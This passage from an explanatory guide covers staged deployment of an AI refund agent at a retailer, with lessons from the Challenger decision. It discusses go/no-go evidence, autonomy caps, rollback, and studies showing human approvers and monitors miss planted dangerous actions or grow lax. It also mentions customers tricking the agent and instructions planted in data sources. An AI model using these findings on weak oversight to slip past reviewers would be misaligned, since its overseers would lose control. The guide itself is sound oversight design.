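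NASA's booster managers at the Marshall Space Flight Center didn't accept the reasoning. One of them, George Hardy, said he was appalled by the advice but wouldn't launch against it. Thiokol then asked for five minutes off the line and took about 30. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch until they saw that nobody was listening. A senior vice president asked Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Four managers made the decision without polling the engineers. At about 11 p.m., Kilminster read out a recommendation to launch, and later signed a fax confirming it.

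Lund told the Commission that Thiokol had always had to show Marshall that it was ready to fly. That evening, he said, the company instead tried to prove that the booster would fail, and "we couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work". Boisjoly had no measurements to quantify the danger, and nobody had good evidence that the joint was safe at 26°F. The managers treated the lack of proof that it would fail as a reason to launch.

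Each person in the teleconference lacked something that effective challenge requires. Boisjoly had the expertise but not the standing to stop the launch. Lund had both, but NASA was a major customer of his company, Thiokol, and the Commission concluded that Thiokol changed its position to accommodate NASA.

At about 5 a.m., William Lucas, Marshall's director, learned that some people at Thiokol had advised against launching below 53°F. He testified that he didn't pass this on, partly because he had seen the fax with Kilminster's signature. The fax recorded the final answer but not that most of the engineers opposed it. The retailer's table should therefore include any objection in the objector's own words, with the reply beside it.

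NASA had no launch criterion for the temperature of the joint, and Lawrence Mulloy, the booster manager at Marshall, objected to creating one on the eve of the launch. Anyone who believes in fixed bars should take his argument seriously. But fixing bars early is meant to stop people from lowering them once they know the results. It shouldn't stop anyone from raising a new danger, as the retailer did when it added a bar for midnight refunds on 23 September.

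After an earlier O-ring failure, NASA imposed a launch constraint in July 1985, and Mulloy waived it for six flights in a row. The senior managers who approved Challenger's launch knew of neither the constraint nor the waivers. The Commission found that managers had come to see the problem as "an acceptable flight risk" (Los Angeles Times, 1986). An expiry date alone might not have helped, because Mulloy renewed the waiver for each flight. The retailer should have someone more senior sign any renewal, and should show the number of renewals in the table.

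Some participants remembered the evening differently. Mulloy denied telling Thiokol to reconsider, Hardy said everyone had been free to speak, and Lund and his colleague recalled the managers' final discussion as calm and rational. *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, notes that the Commission's interpretation has dominated discussion of the accident. There is no doubt, though, that Thiokol reversed its recommendation and that what the senior managers saw left out the engineers' objections.

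### Missing evidence means no-go

The lesson of the teleconference is that whoever wants write access has to supply the evidence. If a required result is missing, the decision is no-go, and objectors don't have to prove that the agent will fail. A result counts as missing if nobody ran the test, or if the test was inconclusive or used a different version of the agent.

If any gap in testing can block a release, a nervous reviewer could delay it forever, because someone can always think of another test. *Structure Before Intelligence* (2026) addresses this well by separating required checks from optional ones in its instructions for a release reviewer, which is itself a language model. The reviewer can approve, reject or answer "uncertain", and only approval allows the release. "Uncertain" is reserved for contradictory evidence or a required check that is missing or inconclusive. Optional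 checks can be skipped, but if one is run, its result counts.

The retailer can apply the same principle by listing the required tests in advance. A reviewer who later wants another test must name the failure it would detect and add it to the table with an owner and a date. For a danger like the one Boisjoly raised, a day's delay would have been minor compared with the possible loss.

The Federal Reserve accepts that a bank with an urgent business need may have to use a model before finishing its checks, and suggests limiting the model's use and monitoring it more closely. Drafting is already a limited use of the agent, so the retailer can say no to unsupervised refunds and still get some help before the holidays.

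### Letting software fill in the table

Collecting all this evidence by hand is slow. *Building Deployment Gates for LLMs and AI Agents in Financial Services* (De Jesus, 2026) describes scripts that collect it, which came out of work with one of the world's five largest banks. This is a vendor's account of its own software, since De Jesus writes for Langfuse, whose product stores the results. It doesn't name the bank or report how the bank's systems performed afterwards.

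The bank already required test results, sign-offs and documentation before any model reached production, but these took weeks to produce, and the system had often changed by then. Scripts now run a model or agent on a fixed set of questions, score each answer, and store the prompt version and the full record of every run. An agent must meet all its thresholds at once. One that analyses company reports, for example, needs 85% accuracy and must use its calculator on at least 90% of the questions that call for it. Risk officers can see on a single screen what passed, on which questions and when, and people still give the final sign-off.

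In the published example, Claude Sonnet answered 81.3% of 150 financial questions correctly and missed the 85% bar. Its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 74% to 87%, so it may have been good enough to meet the bar, but the test didn't show that. The more serious problem is that the gate compares only the average with the bar, so a model with 128 correct answers would have passed at 85.3% even though its true rate could have been as low as 80%.

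The published code also breaks the rule on missing evidence, because it averages only the answers that have a score. If the scoring failed on 50 of the 150 questions, the gate would use the average of the other 100 and could still pass the model. The accuracy check also accepts numbers within 5% of the right one, which would be wrong for refunds. The retailer's agent could refund $41.50 for a $40 kettle and get full marks.

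Software with more careful checks also makes mistakes. Zeloni and colleagues simulated new versions whose true pass rate had dropped by five percentage points. With 200 test cases, a simple comparison of averages let through 29% of these worse versions, and the stricter setting of their own statistical gate let through 22%. That setting also held up 24% of unchanged versions. Scripts can fill in most of the retailer's table and save weeks of work, but a person still has to check whether the test could have detected the problem.

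### Whether signatures are only paperwork

Many people signed off on Challenger's launch, but the Commission found no mention of the O-ring problem in several inches of readiness documents. A company that copies the form of the process could easily get the same result, with four people signing a table that none of them has read. Requiring several signatures may even make each person less careful, because the engineer assumes that security checked the logs and security assumes that the operator did. It also lets each of them blame someone else after an accident.

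There is little evidence that such records make systems safer. NIST's *Effectiveness of the AI RMF* (2023) leaves evaluation of the agency's own framework to future work and encourages companies to check whether it has helped them.

Shared blame is a greater worry when everyone signs the same sentence, such as "ready for production", than when each person signs for different rows and one person makes the final decision. With separate rows, if a refund goes out without a log entry, the retailer knows whose statement to examine first.

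To keep sign-off from becoming mere paperwork, the system can withhold write access until everyone has signed. Tuan and Sanyal build their gate into the software the agents run on, so an application can't bypass it. At the retailer, the payment system could be set to issue the agent's key only when the table records a go decision and all four signatures for that version. Otherwise, the engineer could switch on refunds during a busy week and ask for the signatures later.

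The retailer can also check whether the table is working. Its record of decisions should include some refusals. If the last 20 decisions were all "go", the engineers may be submitting only agents that are ready, or nobody may be reading the evidence. To find out, the retailer can submit a table with a missing result, or with a log from the wrong version, without telling the signers, and see whether anyone refuses to sign.

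Waivers should mostly end with a fix or a withdrawn permission. If the owner has renewed the latency waiver five times, the real limit is 22 seconds, and the table should list that figure. Someone should also compare the agent's active keys with the table each month. If a key can cancel orders but no row allows it, the company is granting permissions without using the table.

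## Extending write access in steps and taking it back

The go decision of 5 October allows the retailer's agent to issue refunds of up to $200 on its own. The retailer can extend access to that limit in steps, using live results to decide when to take the next one.

### The steps after a go

The plan might look like this, with every entry invented:

| Step | Entry condition | What the retailer measures | What ends the step early |
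|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode on live requests | A signed go and a read-only credential | Proposals that differ from what staff did, and which was right | The agent proposes a write that would be a ship blocker |
| Refunds after a person approves | A week in shadow mode without such a proposal | Wrong proposals, and how many planted wrong ones reviewers catch | A ship blocker, or reviewers catch fewer than 80% |
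| Up to 50 unsupervised refunds a day | 74 clean runs on live requests | Every refund, checked the next morning | Any of the withdrawal rules below |
| Up to 1,000 unsupervised refunds a day | 1,497 clean runs on live requests | A random 100 refunds a day, complaints and the total paid | Any of the withdrawal rules below |

A live run counts as clean only if the agent's proposal was right without correction. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of agents that run IT services, recommends a similar order and bases each promotion on how the agent has used the authority it already has. A more capable model does not justify skipping a step.

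Shadow mode reveals problems in the work around the agent, though it can't show the effects of a write. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), a guide for small and medium-sized companies, mentions missing data, needless handovers and corrections that staff make without anyone noticing. It also lists autonomous payment among the uses to avoid, along with dismissing employees. That is a sensible default for a company whose payment system can't enforce a limit. The main argument for going further than the guide advises is that the retailer's payment system can enforce one.

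*Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues, 2026) describes similar steps at the company T-Tech. The customer-support software first recorded how staff handled cases, then proposed actions that staff accepted or corrected. A second model learned from those decisions to score new proposals, and the system carried out only those with high scores. At first, a person still had to confirm the end of each session. Removing that confirmation reduced staff time from 188 to 150 seconds per customer, with no significant change in quality. The system eventually handled 45% of sessions without staff. These are the company's own results, and irreversible account changes still needed approval, so the results provide little evidence about payments.

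*AI-Augmented CI/CD Pipelines* (2025) proposes numerical conditions for giving more autonomy to agents that help release software. An agent may act with approval after 85% accuracy over 30 recommendations, and within narrow limits after 90% agreement with reviewers over 50 actions. It gets almost full autonomy after 100 deployments with 95% success and no policy violations. Fixing the conditions in advance is a good idea, but these counts are too small to prove much. A hundred deployments without a violation are compatible with a true violation rate of 3%, which would mean 30 violations a day at the retailer.

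### Matching the cap to the evidence

The number of clean runs the retailer needs depends on how many refunds the agent may issue. With 50 unsupervised refunds a day, the tolerated loss of $150 allows an error rate of:

$150 ÷ (50 × $75) = 0.04, or 4%

Supporting a 4% bar at 95% confidence takes 74 clean runs. The same calculation gives the other caps:

| Unsupervised refunds a day | Error rate that $150 allows | Clean runs needed | Most the agent could pay out in a day |
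|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4% | 74 | $10,000 |
| 100 | 2% | 149 | $20,000 |
| 250 | 0.8% | 373 | $50,000 |
| 500 | 0.4% | 748 | $60,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.2% | 1,497 | $60,000 |

The last two rows stop at $60,000 because the payment system blocks anything above that daily total.

The agent's refunds under each cap provide the evidence for raising it. A week at each cap is more sensible than two days, because some complaints take longer than two days to arrive and weekend requests may differ from weekday ones. Two days would provide enough runs if every refund were right, and the agent could then go from 50 to 1,000 refunds a day in eight days. If a refund is wrong, the agent needs more runs, under a plan fixed in advance as in staging.

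Software should choose the 50 requests at random from those the agent would handle at the full cap. If staff pick easy ones, or the agent takes the first 50 after midnight, clean runs will be weak evidence of how it would handle the other 950.

The calculation limits only the average loss. On the worst day, the agent could issue 50 wrong refunds of $200 each and lose $10,000, which is 67 times the tolerated amount. This could happen if a customer found a way to trick the agent and posted it online. More clean runs would not reduce this maximum, so before the first unsupervised refund, the owner has to decide whether the retailer could bear the loss. If not, a limit of $50 per refund would reduce the maximum to $2,500.

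### Whether human approval catches errors

Reviewers approve nearly every request, which weakens the protection that approval is supposed to give the retailer while the agent builds its record. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 97% of requests to run a command but reject 39% of whole plans.

Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which it replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. However, the company was promoting that check as a replacement for manual approval, and the testers were in a test environment with nothing of their own to lose. People may be more careful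 with their employer's money, but the decline suggests that someone who approves refunds all day may also become less careful as the day goes on.

Suppose the agent proposes a wrong refund on 1% of 1,000 requests a day. The retailer would lose $750 a day without review and $150 if reviewers caught 80% of the errors. If they caught only 13.6%, it would lose $648 and still pay for about 17 hours of reviewing.

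Scrutiny may also decline over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's record to 36.8% in the second. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% between reviewers' earliest and latest reviews. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers hadn't simply become more lenient. However, the agents may have improved, and the study didn't directly measure code quality.

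Part of the problem is what reviewers get to see. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports of damage to files. In 80 of them the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request showed a command without its effect on the files. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested four designs for such requests on 80 volunteers:

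| What the request shows | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's rules and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from showing more facts. The gain from stating the effect could be due to chance, and half of the proposals were malicious, a higher share than a refund reviewer would see. The retailer should still use the fullest design, because "This would be the second $80 refund on this order" gives the reviewer a reason to stop that "Refund $80 on order 1182?" does not.

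A high approval rate doesn't prove that approval has become a formality. If the agent is right 99.8% of the time, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.8% of its refunds. PagerDuty, which sells software for handling outages, has the same difficulty interpreting approval rates. Its *Before AI Ships Code, Show Me the Receipts* (2026) describes a plan to let agents ship some code changes without review. The company sorts changes into 50 groups, by ten kinds of work and five levels of impact, and tracks how often people approve the agent's change without asking for revisions. It concedes that such an approval may mean that the code was excellent or that nobody looked closely. A group becomes eligible to skip review only when it has enough examples and its approval rate is above the threshold for that group. The account gives neither the required number of examples nor the thresholds, and no change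 had shipped without review under this plan when it appeared in July 2026.

Rejections are hard to interpret too. Borovkov and colleagues estimated that 37.2% of the suggestions staff rejected were acceptable. Staff often rejected these only because they preferred different wording.

The retailer can test how carefully reviewers check refunds by adding deliberately wrong proposals to the queue, with software that blocks them even if a reviewer clicks "approve". If reviewers catch less than the required 80% of these, approval has become a formality, whatever their overall approval rate. The retailer can then give each person fewer refunds per shift, rotate reviewers or improve the approval request. Until the catch rate recovers, it should apply the same cap to approved refunds as to unsupervised ones.

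Some problems remain even when a careful person takes over. Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle* describes a 2024 experiment at the Chinese shopping site Taobao that covered 680,676 chats. Staff could rescue a chat when the agent couldn't resolve it, but generally not when the customer was already frustrated. Although the models were older than today's, the retailer should still let customers ask for a person early.

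### When to take access back

The four people write the withdrawal rules before the first live refund, because an owner with a long queue will find reasons to keep a faulty agent running. Their rules might be:

| Event | What happens at once | Who may restore access |
|---|---|---|
| Any ship blocker in production | The payment system rejects all the agent's refunds | All four people, after a fix and new tests |
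| Error budget used up | Every refund needs approval | The owner, after someone has found the cause and the agent has new clean runs |
| Monitoring lost | The refund tool holds new refunds | The operator, after someone has checked the refunds made during the gap |

An error budget is the total loss the owner will accept over a period. At $150 a day, the budget for 30 days is $4,500, or 60 wrong refunds at the average cost. While the cap is 50 refunds a day, the retailer checks them all and counts the errors directly. When the cap is 1,000 a day, it checks 100, so each wrong refund it finds represents about ten, and the sixth uses up the budget. Because the sample is small, an agent with half the tolerated error rate would still use up its budget in about one month in 12. The retailer can accept this because the only penalty is that the agent's refunds need approval for a period.

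Monitoring counts as lost if log entries stop arriving, nobody is on call or staff skip the daily sample. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* goes further and proposes returning an agent to shadow mode whenever the set of systems sending monitoring data changes. This is a reasonable precaution, since a fall in recorded errors may only mean that the software has stopped recording them.

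The daily sample matters more as the agent gains freedom. PagerDuty points out that once changes ship without review, the approval data that justified skipping review stops coming in. It plans to sample shipped changes, track those that engineers later reverse, and sometimes return a group to full review. Its engineering leaders decide when to reduce an agent's freedom, which they may also want to do before a major launch. For payments, software should stop the agent automatically and people should decide whether to restore access, because a mistaken stop delays some refunds, while an hour spent finding the right manager could cost the retailer $8,300.

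Withdrawing the agent's write access works only if staff can take over its requests. The retailer's staff have time for 100 requests a day before the holidays, so stopping the agent completely would add 900 requests a day to the queue. The owner should arrange extra staff or longer reply times in advance, or there will be strong pressure to switch the agent back on. It also helps to withdraw access for only some requests. T-Tech disables automation only for the type of request in which quality has dropped, and the retailer could do the same for discounted bundles.

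### Revoking credentials and reversing writes

To revoke access, the operator disables the agent's key in the payment system, ends any open sessions and cancels queued refunds. The operator then sends a small test refund with the old key and confirms that the payment system rejects it. This is much easier when the agent has its own key, because disabling one it shared with staff would lock them out too.

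Reversing what the agent has already done is harder than revoking its access. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory between tasks, calls rollback the rarest capability in these systems and says that undoing payments or deletions is rarer still. *POLAR* (2026) traces the usual method to the saga pattern of 1987, in which each step of a long transaction has a compensating action that software can run if a later step fails.

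At the retailer, a wrong refund involves a payment, a change of order status and an email to the customer. Software can reset the status and send a correction, but the retailer can only ask for the money back or write it off. Restoring last night's database would make things worse, because it would erase everything customers and staff had done since without recovering the money.

According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), an agent restarted from an earlier point may rebuild a slightly different request, which the receiving system then treats as new. The retailer avoids paying a refund twice only because its refund tool keeps one reference for each approved refund.

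The retailer should rehearse revoking the agent's write access and reversing its changes in the same drill. AWS, which sells cloud services for running agents, recommends testing rollback every quarter in *AGENTOPS06-BP03 Establish SME-driven validation and business approval workflows*. The engineer could create 50 wrong refunds in staging, and the operator would have an hour to stop the agent and find all 50 in the log. Reviewers can then judge the repair using the questions in *SecondChance* (2026), a benchmark for how agents recover from errors. They check whether the wrong fields are right again, whether the customer was told about the error and agreed to the correction before it was made, and whether anything else changed without the customer's agreement.

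### Changes that reopen the decision

Any change to the versions in the go/no-go table reopens the decision, but a new greeting doesn't need as much testing as a new model. AWS divides changes into three tiers:

- Low risk, such as minor prompt wording or logging settings: automated tests only.
- Medium risk, such as connecting a new tool or restructuring the prompt: automated tests and a colleague's review.
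- High risk, such as a new model, more autonomy, a new category of tool or changed safeguards: automated tests and approval from several people, including the technical lead and the business owner.

This is a good way to save reviewers' time, and AWS runs the automated tests first so that nobody has to review a change that fails them. The weak point is the lowest tier, which covers only edits that can't materially alter behaviour, because the engineer has to judge whether an edit qualifies before the tests have run. An engineer could treat adding "Be generous with loyal customers" as a minor wording change, even though it could materially alter what the agent does.

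Training material from Anthropic gives a similar example, with invented data. An engineer shortens an agent's instructions and removes a line about not logging full responses, which seems safe because other checks already look for personal data. The agent then logs a customer's name and phone number, and one test catches it. Anthropic recommends 20 to 50 such tests, taken from real tasks and run after every change and on a schedule. Each production incident should become a permanent test. Finding broken behaviour this way takes little effort, but 50 tests are far too few to show that an agent meets the retailer's 0.2% bar.

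The retailer might therefore set its own retests:

| Change | Retest |
|---|---|
| Prompt wording | 50 regression tests and the blocker tests, then 74 new requests |
| Model | Every row of the table, then all the steps again from shadow mode |
| New version of a tool | Forbidden requests sent straight to the tool, timeouts, and the tasks that use it |
| New tool or higher refund limit | A new inventory row, exposure and bars, then a new decision |
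| Lower refund limit | A check that the payment system enforces it |
| New data source, such as product reviews | Planted instructions in that source, and the tasks that use it |

After a change of wording, 74 clean runs support only 50 refunds a day. The new version can handle those 50 while the approved version handles the rest, and its cap rises as before. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) calls such a trial a "canary" stage and suggests shadow mode or approval instead for agents that modify records. During the trial, the owner must tolerate up to another $150 a day. If that is too much, the new version can start with approval.

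### Keeping the checks proportionate

Checks accumulate because people add one after each incident and rarely remove any. In *The Tax on the Happy Path* (Meiklejohn, 2026), a developer explains why he removed a gate he had built to control his coding agents. Every change needed a permit that listed the files it could touch, its risk level and the tests offered as evidence. Riskier changes also needed a proof file, which software created by running those tests and recording a fingerprint of the code.

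In about 100 automated runs over roughly a week, the gate failed four changes. The ordinary tests also failed all four, for the same reasons, and the gate never blocked a change for touching the wrong files. Each time someone merged other work, the fingerprint changed and the tests had to run again, up to five or six times for one change, so the gate caused more reruns as the project moved faster. Meiklejohn removed it in April 2026.

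He concluded that a gate should catch failures that other checks miss, and that passing it should cost less than the failures it prevents. He was probably right about this gate, but a week is a short time, and a check against a rare disaster may find nothing for years. The retailer shouldn't remove its test for double refunds just because it keeps passing. It can test whether a check is needed by planting a fault that only that check should detect. If a cheaper check also detects the fault, the retailer can drop the expensive one. It should also avoid Meiklejohn's reruns by tying each result to the files that affect it, so that a new email template doesn't invalidate the payment tests.

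Approval of every refund deserves the same scrutiny. At an invented wage of $25 an hour, 17 hours of reviewing cost about $420 a day. If the agent proposes wrong refunds on 1% of requests and reviewers catch 80% of them, approval prevents $600 a day in losses, which is more than it costs. If the error rate falls to 0.2%, approval prevents only $120 a day, which is less than it costs. The retailer could then require approval only for refunds above $100, where each mistake costs more and reviewers have few enough requests to read them properly.
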